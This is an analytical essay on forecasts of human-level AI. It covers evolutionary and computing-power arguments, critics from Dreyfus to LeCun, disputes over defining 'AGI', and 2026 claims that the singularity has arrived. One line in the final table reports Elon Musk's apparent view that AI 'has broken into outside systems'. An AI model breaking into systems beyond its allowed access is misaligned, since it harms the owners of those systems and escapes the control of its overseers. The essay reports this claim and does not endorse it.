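Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a gap in this reasoning. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might take so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, everyone who studies their own planet's history will find that intelligence evolved there, because otherwise they wouldn't exist to study it. So it isn't obvious that we can learn from our own existence whether intelligence is easy or nearly impossible to evolve.

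Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question in probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. According to the self-indication assumption, anyone who exists should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The same reasoning strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be far more beings like us. Shulman and Bostrom noted that somebody who reasons this way should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence evolves easily, despite very strong biological evidence to the contrary.

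Many people find that hard to accept. Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from the observers who actually exist. You then learn nothing about the coin merely from existing, and we likewise learn nothing merely from having evolved. But other facts about life on Earth can still count as evidence.

Fairly clever animals evolved several times. Observers are bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, however hard it was to evolve, so other lineages are better evidence of the difficulty. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use separately. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. It is therefore probably not very hard for evolution to get from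 a primitive nervous system to an animal like this. Less is known about how hard it was to evolve a nervous system, which happened only once, or to get from a crow's abilities to a human's.

Timing gives further evidence of how many very unlikely steps evolution needed. If it had to complete *n* such steps in order, its chance of finishing within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets where it finishes, a share of 0.8ⁿ do so in the first four fifths of the time available. Earth is one of these, since it is about 4.5 billion years old and has perhaps 1.1 billion years left before the sun makes it uninhabitable. The share is 21% for seven steps but about one in 70,000 for fifty, so Earth's history is compatible with a few very unlikely steps but hardly with fifty. Shulman and Bostrom added that probably no more than one such step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors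 separated from those of chimpanzees.

All this makes it less likely that evolution was absurdly lucky, but engineers still need a way to do what it did. Simply rerunning it is out of reach. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive in animals at any time. To simulate that many through a billion years of evolution within a single year, using the simple neuron model, a computer would need

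10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷

operations a second. Their full range, for different models, was 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. If the fastest computers improve tenfold every 6.7 years, the rate Shulman and Bostrom used, they will need about 125 years from 2025 to reach 10³⁷. Engineers could leave out much of what evolution spent its time on, such as the endless contest between parasites and immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such savings would cut the cost by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

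Engineers may instead find a shortcut, as they did with flight. Shulman and Bostrom observed that any reason to expect a shortcut must come from somewhere other than evolution, and that anyone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument. Chalmers took these doubts seriously. He still thought the evolutionary argument had some value, but he relied mainly on the argument from emulation.

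### Disaster, indifference and restraint

People might be able to build human-level machines and still not do it. Chalmers listed disasters and shortages of energy or money as possible obstacles, and added that people may lose interest or actively prevent the work. He thought a failure of motive, of either kind, was the most likely reason for an intelligence explosion not to happen.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz replied that the likelihood of Chalmers's conclusion depends on the likelihood of defeaters, which are things that would stop people from building human-level AI. Someone who is 95% sure that people could build it within three centuries, but sees a 30% chance that something will stop them, should put the chance that they will build it at about two thirds.

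Harris considered only catastrophes as things that could stop progress, and took the will to continue for granted. He said that the train had left the station and there was "no brake to pull". Bostrom has made a more general claim, which leaves open whether people will keep trying. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, he proposed that people will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that they do not stop trying.

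Events in 2026 suggest that AI companies can choose whether to keep advancing. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate on the speed of progress. ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with him. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it was confident of having better safeguards. Since a company can pause training, continuing is also a decision, as was President Trump's vow never to "stifle" AI.

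When Chalmers talked with cadets and staff at the military academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government would probably not block human-level AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Such competition is a good reason to expect development to continue, but this is a prediction about what governments will want, and von Neumann's pessimism about bans shows how such predictions can fail.

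A slowdown doesn't refute Harris's or Chalmers's argument, though, because it only delays human-level machines and neither argument depends on a date. Restraint would refute them only if it lasted. Suppose every country agreed to stop, and in each decade there was a 10% chance that somebody broke the agreement. The agreement would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving a century and about a 4% chance of surviving three. Indifference might last longer, because nobody has to enforce it. If software did the accounts well enough, the owner of an accounting office might never pay for a version that could also calm an angry client.

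### What follows if the premises hold

If Chalmers's premises are true and nothing intervenes, a machine will some day do what an average person can do. He gives no date more precise than "within centuries", which he bases on guesses about how fast brain science will advance. Someone who accepts the conclusion still has no reason to expect the machine in 2035 rather than 2235, and can't say what kind of machine it will be.

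The argument depends most on the premise that people will find a method that keeps improving until it reaches the human level. Most of the other premises are easier to defend. There is little evidence that anything non-physical steers the brain, a ranking is enough to say when a machine has caught up, and a worldwide halt would have to last for centuries. The brain proves that matter can be intelligent, but not that people will work out how to copy it or that their current methods will reach the human level. A critic can accept everything Harris and Chalmers said about brains and still expect today's language models to level off well short of a person.

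## The case that present progress does not lead to human-level intelligence

People who doubt that AI is approaching human-level intelligence may mean that current methods won't reach it, that no method will reach it soon, or that no machine ever will. Only the last of these claims conflicts with what Harris and Chalmers argued. Someone who doubts current methods can still expect AGI within ten years, from a method that most companies are neglecting.

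### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed AI research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He found early success followed by unexpected difficulty in each. A chess program announced by Simon and his colleagues lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old novice. That same year Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrongly forecast that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years.

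Dreyfus rejected the assumption that thinking lies on a continuum, so that any better program brings machines closer to human intelligence. He compared people who hold this view to a man trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree, who makes steady progress until he gets to the top. He later called the mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

In a 1960 survey of machine translation that Dreyfus quoted, Bar-Hillel wrote that researchers had solved many problems quickly and concluded that a working system was near. But he argued that they had solved the simplest problems, and that the few that remained were very hard. His best-known example is the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. To translate it, you have to know that a toy box fits in a playpen and not in a writing pen, and no dictionary or grammar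 contains that fact.

The first-step fallacy is a real error, but knowing about it isn't enough to identify which early successes can lead to the goal. In 1926 the engineer Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose 41 feet, lower than many trees. Engineers could extend his method to reach the moon, which they could not do with tree climbing. A critic therefore needs a reason to think a particular method will stop short of human-level intelligence.

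### What Dreyfus thought was missing

Dreyfus argued that digital computers lacked several human abilities. A chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising without examining every move there, because people take in a lot at the edge of their attention. Someone solving a problem sees which of its features matter. People also tolerate ambiguity and are only as precise as the situation requires. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus emphasized the body more. People can ride a bicycle or walk through a crowd without following rules they could state, and he thought the rest of intelligence depended on such skills and on the common sense that comes from living in the world.

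His most careful argument was about ambiguity. A word's meaning depends on its context, but the context is made up of other words that are just as ambiguous. A computer that had to determine each word's meaning before using it as context could therefore not determine the first one.

This circle is easier to escape than it looks. Suppose *x* = 1 + *y*/2 and *y* = 1 + *x*/2. Each number depends on the other, but a computer can find both by guessing 0 for each and applying the equations repeatedly. Its guesses for both numbers become 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approach the right answer, 2. The networks behind today's language models handle words in a loosely similar way. They start with a rough representation of each word and revise it many times based on other words.

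Dreyfus placed riddles, translation in context and the recognition of distorted patterns beyond digital computers, and thought they could play only a small part in chess. Digital computers now do all of these things, and language models can interpret "pen" as an enclosure in "the box was in the pen". Dreyfus lost a chess game to an MIT program in 1967. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for explaining that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported a robot arm that won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people.

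Dreyfus was right on a narrower point, that programmers would not achieve translation or vision by writing down rules. They did succeed at chess, where Deep Blue combined hand-written rules for judging positions with an enormous search. Dreyfus also allowed that a different kind of machine might succeed, and quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that worked with patterns and "vague similarities". Neural networks fit that description well, but engineers run them on ordinary digital chips, which Dreyfus's argument ruled out. He remarked that people did make gold from lead after they gave up alchemy and learned nuclear physics, so he was not claiming in 1965 that machines would never match human intelligence.

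### Computers as powerful as an insect

Bostrom had a simpler explanation for the early failures, which was that computers were too slow for any program to succeed. His lower estimate for the human brain was 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100 million times the speed of the computers that AI researchers used in the 1970s and 1980s. Those managed about 10⁶, which he compared to the brain of an insect. He concluded that the stagnation showed that AI was harder than some pioneers had thought, but not that it would never be achieved.

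Computing became much cheaper during those decades, but researchers didn't get faster machines. Bostrom quoted Moravec's explanation that their budgets shrank just as quickly. Researchers used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s.

Slow hardware explains well why neural networks took so long to succeed. Researchers were using backpropagation by 1986, but their success in 2012 required fast parallel chips and large datasets. Slow hardware is a poor explanation for the failure of hand-written rules, because the CYC team entered facts for decades, on ever faster machines, without producing a general intelligence. So slow hardware is a good answer to someone who infers from past failure that AI is impossible, but it doesn't show that any particular method will work on fast hardware. Supercomputers have now passed both of Bostrom's 1998 estimates of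 the brain's computing power, so if a method stalls now, its supporters can blame the hardware only by raising the estimate.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell updated Dreyfus's complaint in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which describes four mistakes that lead researchers to expect human-level AI too soon.

One is the first-step fallacy, the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples include a description of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a "step toward general intelligence". That example now looks weak, because OpenAI built GPT-3's successors largely by extending the same method, and they handle a far wider range of tasks. GPT-3 was a step towards more general systems, whether or not such steps can lead to human-level intelligence.

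People also assume that a task is as hard for a machine as it is for them. Researchers at DeepMind called the board game Go one of the most challenging domains. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is much harder for a machine, because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. Moravec's explanation was that perception and movement evolved over a billion years, so we do them well without noticing how difficult they are. This is a good reason not to infer from a machine's success at mathematics that it will soon be able to fix a sink. But Mitchell also listed conversation among the hardest things for machines, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year and a half later.

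"Wishful mnemonics" are names that assume what a researcher has yet to show. Drew McDermott coined the term in 1976 to criticize programmers who called a piece of code "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anybody still believed it understood anything. Mitchell's example was a "reading comprehension" dataset. When machines outscored people on tests like this, headlines announced that computers were getting better at reading than humans, although a machine could do well by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. Her warning applies to what people infer from a test. It doesn't count against a machine's performance on the job itself, because a program's name doesn't affect whether it does a firm's accounts correctly.

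The last fallacy Mitchell describes is that intelligence is all in the brain. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said that understanding documents at a human level would probably take trillions of connections, that the biggest networks then had billions, and that "the hardware people will fix that". Mitchell objected that human concepts seem to depend on having a body, and that emotion and social life may be part of what makes intelligence possible. Chalmers answered that engineers could supply a robot body. Another reply is that language models do a great deal of abstract work without a body. But they may depend on human bodies indirectly, because the people who wrote their training text had bodies and described what it is like to lift, trip and be hungry.

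Mitchell considered it an open question whether larger networks and more data would be enough for human-level AI or whether "something more fundamental is missing". She did not say that such AI is impossible, and she gave no date for it.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in a 2011 article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that creating human-level software by 2045 would require understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building an equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely by then.

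Their main reason was a "complexity brake". With the brain, they wrote, "the more we learn, the more we realize there is to know" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2015). Suppose neuroscientists have a list of 100 questions, and each answer raises 0.9 new questions on average. They will need 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 answers to clear the list. If each answer raises at least one new question, the list never gets shorter. Allen and Greaves expected the brake to ease one day, because the brain is a finite set of neurons that obeys the laws of physics.

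Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen and Greaves had ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. One of those arguments concerns the genome, which has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 million bytes. The instructions for growing a brain would therefore fit on a memory stick, although the adult brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections. This makes it less likely that evolution shaped every structure in the brain separately, as Allen and Greaves suggested. But people may take a very long time to understand even a short set of instructions, especially one that works only inside a living cell.

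Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people could scan and simulate a brain without understanding it, an argument similar to Chalmers's. Allen and Greaves had already objected that the people building the simulation would need to know how each part behaves.

A better answer is that engineers since 2011 have tried to build intelligence from scratch, without waiting for neuroscience, and have trained networks whose workings they still understand poorly. A complexity brake slows progress only where people must understand something before they can improve it. Allen and Greaves believed it applied to AI research too, but AI Impacts objected that they offered no measure of how fast AI was progressing or how far it had to go. The brake could matter again if current methods stall and engineers need a theory to work out why.

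### Curves that level off

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that natural growth never stays exponential. It follows an S-shaped curve, on which the rate of growth depends both on how much growth has happened and on how much remains:

d*X*/d*t* = *αX*(1 − *X*/*M*), which gives *X* = *M* / (1 + e^(−*α*(*t* − *t*₀))).

Here *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the halfway point and *α* sets the steepness. While *X* is far below *M*, the bracketed term in the first equation is close to 1 and the growth is nearly exponential.

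Suppose people score 500 on some scale, while machines start at 1 and at first double their score every year. The table compares exponential growth with two S-curves.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 4,000 | Ceiling of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 15.4 |
| 6 | 64 | 63 | 55 |
| 8 | 256 | 241 | 156 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 815 | 288 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,024 | 364 |

For the first four years, the scores stay within 4% of each other, so rough measurements can't tell them apart. But machines pass people shortly after year 9 with the high ceiling, only slightly later than with no ceiling, and never pass them with the low ceiling.

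This example also shows that the S-curve argument settles little about human-level AI. Every real curve may level off, but it could do so above or below human level. Modis was arguing against Kurzweil's singularity, which requires far more growth than human-level AI does. His figures even give optimists some support. He thought most people would notice the difference once the exponential was 15% above the S-curve, which happens when growth has reached about 13% of its ceiling. So if a trend still looks cleanly exponential, its ceiling is probably at least seven times the current level.

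Forecasting a ceiling has proved about as hard as forecasting a date. Modis put the ceiling for Internet use at 72% of Americans and 33% of people outside the United States and the European Union. More than 90% of Americans are now online, and about two thirds of the world's population were by 2024. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) studied energy technologies, whose growth forecasters have systematically underestimated, and identified biases in the standard ways of fitting S-curves.

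Kurzweil replied that a new S-curve starts when an old one flattens. Modis (2011) accepted that this can happen but expected a slow period between curves. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he pointed out that an exponential trend would have produced major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and said none had come. He used his own curve to place the next milestone around 2033, and suggested it might be a cluster of achievements in fields including AI and robotics. Many of the AI researchers in Bostrom's survey expected human-level machines later than that, though Modis was not forecasting the same event.

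### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, the best-known critic of the current method, helped create the networks it uses. He won a Turing Award in 2018 and spent many years at Meta before launching his own company, AMI Labs, in January 2026. According to Brown University (2026), he said in a lecture that investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into an industry that was counting on large language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called that idea "complete BS". He doesn't deny that the models are useful, and in an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World* he agreed that there was a market for them.

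LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, which predicts what the world will be like after a given action. A system with a world model can plan. To move a full cup of tea across a table, it would predict the results of several pushes and choose one that doesn't spill it. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and according to SBS's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI to Challenge the LLM Paradigm with World Models* (2026), LeCun believes they therefore have no structured understanding of the physical world. He wants to train systems on video, sound and scientific measurements instead.

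He also argues from the quantity of data. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* gives his estimate that a competitive language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, nearly all the freely available text on the Internet. At two million bytes a second, 10¹⁴ bytes is about 14,000 hours of video. A child awake twelve hours a day sees that much in a little over three years.

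The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because each frame of a video is nearly the same as the one before, while text already condenses a good deal of human thought. People blind from birth receive far less data through their senses and grow up just as intelligent, so the number of bytes can't be what matters most. But blind children do learn by touching and moving things, which a language model can't do.

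LeCun has underestimated what text can teach. On a podcast in January 2022, he said that no text explained that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. ChatGPT could answer such questions within a year or so. There is also some evidence that predicting sequences can produce a world model. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on only lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered this activity, its predicted moves changed to match. But Othello, with its 64 squares and exact rules, is much simpler than a kitchen, and answering a question about a table is much easier than clearing one.

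LeCun has a company to promote, as do the people who disagree with him, but at least one rival partly agrees with him. Fortune (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and leads development of its Gemini models, also said at Davos in January that language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. He called current systems "nowhere near" AGI. A year earlier he had put AGI five to ten years away, so he evidently expects researchers to find what is missing fairly soon.

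In the self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) grants that larger models cover an enormous range of tasks, but thinks they remain "broader narrow intelligence" because people must still choose their design, training settings and prompts. The models also cannot change their own structure. A language model with 70 billion parameters remains a language model even when a decision tree (a simple chain of yes-or-no questions) would suit the problem better.

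This argument is weak because people don't turn into decision trees either. An accountant who needs one draws it on paper, and a language model can write a program that builds one. Evolution also determined the general design of the human brain, and we don't think less of human intelligence because of that. Kriuk's point about dependence is stronger. He says that a leading model in 2026 takes far more people to build and operate than a narrow system did in 2016. If so, companies still supply much of the intelligence themselves.

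### Not by this method, not soon, or never

Few of these critics say that machines will never match human intelligence. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, came closest. According to Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), he thought a singularity unlikely ever to occur because the human brain is so complex. LeCun does not rule out human-level machines, since Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* describes human-level reasoning and planning as his company's goal.

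| Claim | Who makes it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Not by this method | Dreyfus, about digital computers; LeCun, about language models; Kriuk, about scale alone | A human-level machine built by that method |
| Not soon | Allen and Greaves, about 2045; Modis, about a singularity this century; Mitchell, without a date | The event happening before the date, if there is one |
| Probably never | Moore, about a singularity | A singularity at any time |

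"Not by this method" is the hardest of these claims to test, because the method keeps changing. Companies already train their language models on images and sound, let them use other software, and reward them for completing tasks. If they add a world model and the result reaches human level, LeCun can say he was right about language models, and the companies can say they built it by improving one. He could settle the matter in advance by naming a task, such as clearing up a kitchen he has chosen, and predicting that no system trained mainly to predict text will manage it by 2030.

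## The case that the definition comes before the date

In 1950, Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game before he predicted when machine intelligence would arrive. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", because the answer depends on what people mean by "think".

Turing knew that the imitation game did not define thinking. He accepted that a machine might think so differently from people that it would lose, but he saw no need to worry about this if a machine could win. He offered the game as a more precise replacement for the question of whether machines can think, but people kept arguing about the original question after machines met his standard in 2025.

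Many people now believe that forecasts of AGI need the same treatment. They argue as follows:

1. A date is always the date of some event.
2. People have not agreed on a test for "human-level intelligence", so the phrase does not pick out one event.
3. Different tests give different dates for the same machines.
4. So people who disagree about the date may agree about the machines and disagree only about a word.

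A predicted date can be checked only if the prediction specifies an event. Fisher and Severini (2025) recall in *Making AI Inevitable* that the American historian Henry Adams derived a law of acceleration from the growth of coal mining and later extended it to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He was wrong if he meant this literally, but if he meant it loosely, there is no specific event to check it against.

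### One machine, four dates

According to Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, a claim that a machine has AGI is undefined, rather than false, until somebody specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the machine may use. One of Majumdar's measures of generality is an average score,

*G* = E[Π(*τ*, *A*; *B*)],

where *A* is the machine, *B* is its budget of time, computing power and so on, *τ* is a task drawn at random from the chosen mix, and Π is the score. The same machine gets a different *G* if the mix changes.

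Suppose an office has desk tasks and physical tasks, and people score 80 on both. A machine scores 95 on desk tasks and 20 on physical ones, where it gains five points a year. If 90% of the tasks are desk tasks, its average is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5, so it already beats people. If 70% are, its average is 72.5, which is below the human score. A stricter examiner might ignore averages and require a score of 80 on at least 95% of tasks.

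| Test | Physical score needed | When the machine passes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 80, with 90% desk tasks | 20 is more than enough | Now |
| Average of 80, with 70% desk tasks | 45 | In 5 years |
| Average of 80, with 50% desk tasks | 65 | In 9 years |
| At least 80 on 95% of tasks, with any of these mixes | 80 | In 12 years |

Four forecasters could agree on every score in every year and still publish dates for AGI twelve years apart because they define it differently. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), suggested testing for this by banning the disputed word and seeing whether people still disagree. These four would no longer disagree. But a forecaster who expected the machine to gain only one point a year would put the 70% test 25 years away instead of five, and would still disagree with the others if the word "AGI" were banned.

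Fisher and Severini think much of the real dispute is of this second kind. Without using a precise definition of AGI, they trace it to beliefs about whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and how technology develops over the long run. So the definition-first argument shows that a dispute about dates *may* be verbal, but you still have to check each one.

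### A word that needs a test

People who make this argument disagree about how flawed the term "AGI" is. The mildest view is that the term is poor but repairable. Philosophers call this kind of repair conceptual engineering. Rudolf Carnap described an early form of it, and gave the example of zoologists replacing the everyday word "fish", which had once covered whales, with a narrower concept that was more useful to them.

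Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applies the method to AGI by asking what purpose the concept must serve and which definitions could serve it. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much help and effort each side is allowed. Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote a definition, what they gain from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may change the rules. A definition isn't false because it comes from a company with a stake in the verdict, but it makes a poor public standard.

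Majumdar is more pessimistic about testing, and argues that no computer program could correctly decide, for every possible machine, whether it has AGI. The argument resembles the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. But an employer only wants to know about one machine and a limited range of work. Suppose the owner of the office gives it 300 tasks drawn at random from her files, and it fails none. If its true failure rate were 1% or more, the chance of it passing all 300 would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. As with her human staff, she still has no proof, and next year's tasks may differ.

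Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can overturn a verdict. In the example above, the machine ties with people when 80% of the tasks are desk tasks, so one more physical task would break the tie. Any pass mark has this problem when scores are close to it, which is a good reason to publish the scores along with the verdict.

Forecasters can do without a true account of intelligence, but they need a stated test. Melanie Mitchell, writing in *Science* in 2024 (*Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*), expected long-term scientific study, rather than media debates or lawsuits, to settle what "AGI" means. People built thermometers in the seventeenth century, about two hundred years before physicists could explain what temperature is. If intelligence is similar, a good definition will arrive late, as a result of research. But two people with thermometers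 could not compare readings until they agreed on fixed points such as melting ice, and forecasters likewise cannot compare predictions until they agree on a test.

### A word that also praises

A more sceptical view is that nobody will accept the repair. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested". Calling something a democracy is partly praise, and people who value different things will go on applying the word differently. He imagined a sport in which no points are counted and the champions are whichever team plays best. Some supporters prize speed and others prize control, so they can agree on everything that happened in a match and still name different champions.

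Aguilera Briones finds that the word "intelligence" has several of Gallie's marks of an essentially contested concept, but doesn't settle whether it has all of them. He predicts that evidence about capabilities won't end the argument on its own. The best support for this prediction is the reaction to a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4. Critics largely accepted what the model had done but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence.

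A more recent quarrel went the same way. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, separate human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking in the way people do. They discuss an article in *Nature* in which Chen and colleagues argue that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. Chen and colleagues concede that nobody can explain in detail how the models came by their abilities, but hold that performance should decide. Subasioglu and Subasioglu take the same concession as a reason to look at mechanism instead. No exam result could settle this, because the two sides want different things from the concept. (Subasioglu and Subasioglu admit that their own preferred term, "True Intelligence", is a term of praise too.)

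Part of their case is factual, however. They point out that a test score depends on exposure as well as ability, since a machine may fail because its training didn't cover the material, or pass because the questions were in its training text. Researchers can reduce this problem by writing new questions after training ends. If the scores then collapsed, supporters of the *Nature* article would have to take that result into account.

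Gallie's prediction also seems too strong for practical purposes. Calling drinking water "safe" praises it as well as describing it, and people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Governments still set limits for lead and bacteria, and laboratories test for them. People can agree on a working test for a contested word when they need one badly enough, even if some of them still think it is the wrong test.

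In *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus, in which researchers believe they are pursuing one goal when they have several. They also warn that it lets people treat a choice about what to value as a purely technical matter. They recommend that researchers state more specific goals and let more kinds of people help choose them. This advice is sensible whether or not the dispute over the term can be settled.

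### No single ladder

The most radical critics think there is nothing to define. Kevin Kelly, who criticised Kurzweil's chart of milestones, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but that would be an odd reason to rank it above or below us.

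Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter make the same point in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). Language models outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract but are very bad at things any child can do. Riemer and Peter conclude that the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute", because people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale.

Kelly infers too much from this. Even without a single scale, one thing is better than another if it is better at everything. After twelve years the machine in the table at least matches people at both kinds of work, so from then on it at least matches them on any mix of the two. Without a single scale, the date when the machine matches people depends on the mix of tasks, but it is no later than year twelve.

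If the definition requires a machine to match people at every ability, the date may be very late. Suppose a machine had to match people at ten unrelated abilities and was equally likely to be ahead or behind on each. It would be ahead on all ten only about once in a thousand cases. The real odds are better because abilities tend to improve together. Even so, a machine could do most of the world's work for decades while still failing at something a toddler finds easy.

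In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is itself specialised for the tasks that mattered to our survival. Magnus Carlsen, they say, seems brilliant at chess only because we compare him with other people, and it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. In their view, we think our intelligence is general because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

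Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that real brains have very little of each, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both sides may be right about the brain. But human limits refute the idea of AGI only if "general" means "able to do everything", and the word rarely means that. A general practitioner, for example, can't treat every disease. If AGI means a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can do, then our specialised range is the standard.

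Goldfeder and colleagues argue more persuasively that imitating people is too narrow an aim. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, which could learn to exceed us at anything important we do and could also do useful things we can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. Somebody would still have to decide which tasks are important and how much each one counts, and that choice moved the date by twelve years in the table.

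### Who said what in 2026

Several prominent people declared in 2026 that AGI or the singularity had arrived, or nearly had. In *AI singularity explained*, Shivam lists the statements up to July in order and notes that the speakers used the same terms for different positions.

| Speaker | Claim | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, March | AGI is already here | AI could build a billion-dollar company, at least briefly |
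| Demis Hassabis, May | We are in the "foothills of the singularity" | It is still ahead, and today's AI agents are a rehearsal |
| Elon Musk, July | "We are in the Singularity" | AI has broken into outside systems and solved open problems |
| Sam Altman, July | We are "in the singularity" | A gradual transformation is under way |
| Jack Clark, October | "The singularity is here" | AI is speeding up science until people struggle to keep up |
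| Stuart Russell, July | Not yet | AI does not yet do a large part of AI research |
| Gary Marcus, July | Not yet | AI fails on every meaning he could find |

The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, when AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang said it already could, but pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to last. He put the chance of 100,000 such systems building Nvidia at zero. Hassabis had said in January that current systems were nowhere near AGI, but by AGI he means a machine that can do almost any cognitive task people can do. The two men could therefore agree about what current machines can do. The Week reported that Huang later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". That is consistent with his claim about AGI, because the singularity is a different event.

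Altman and Russell also disagree less than they seem to. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told *Business Insider* that he did not think the threshold for the singularity had been met, and that he did not think Altman believed it had. As evidence he cited Altman's forecast that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. So Russell accepts Altman's account of the facts, at least for the sake of argument. In a 2025 essay Altman had written of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which he distinguished from an AI system rewriting its own code without people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts Altman's gradual transformation, which begins while daily life still seems normal, with Kurzweil's unmistakable break. Altman can therefore sincerely believe that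 the singularity has begun in his sense, even if Russell is right that it has not begun in the older sense.

The disagreement between Clark and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is almost entirely about the definition of "singularity". Yampolskiy said in July that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity", but Clark's definition in October required only rapid progress. Clark was also more cautious in print than in the lecture. Clark (2026) introduced the lecture in *Import AI 477* by writing that we are "in the early stages of the singularity", which is close to Hassabis's metaphor of the foothills.

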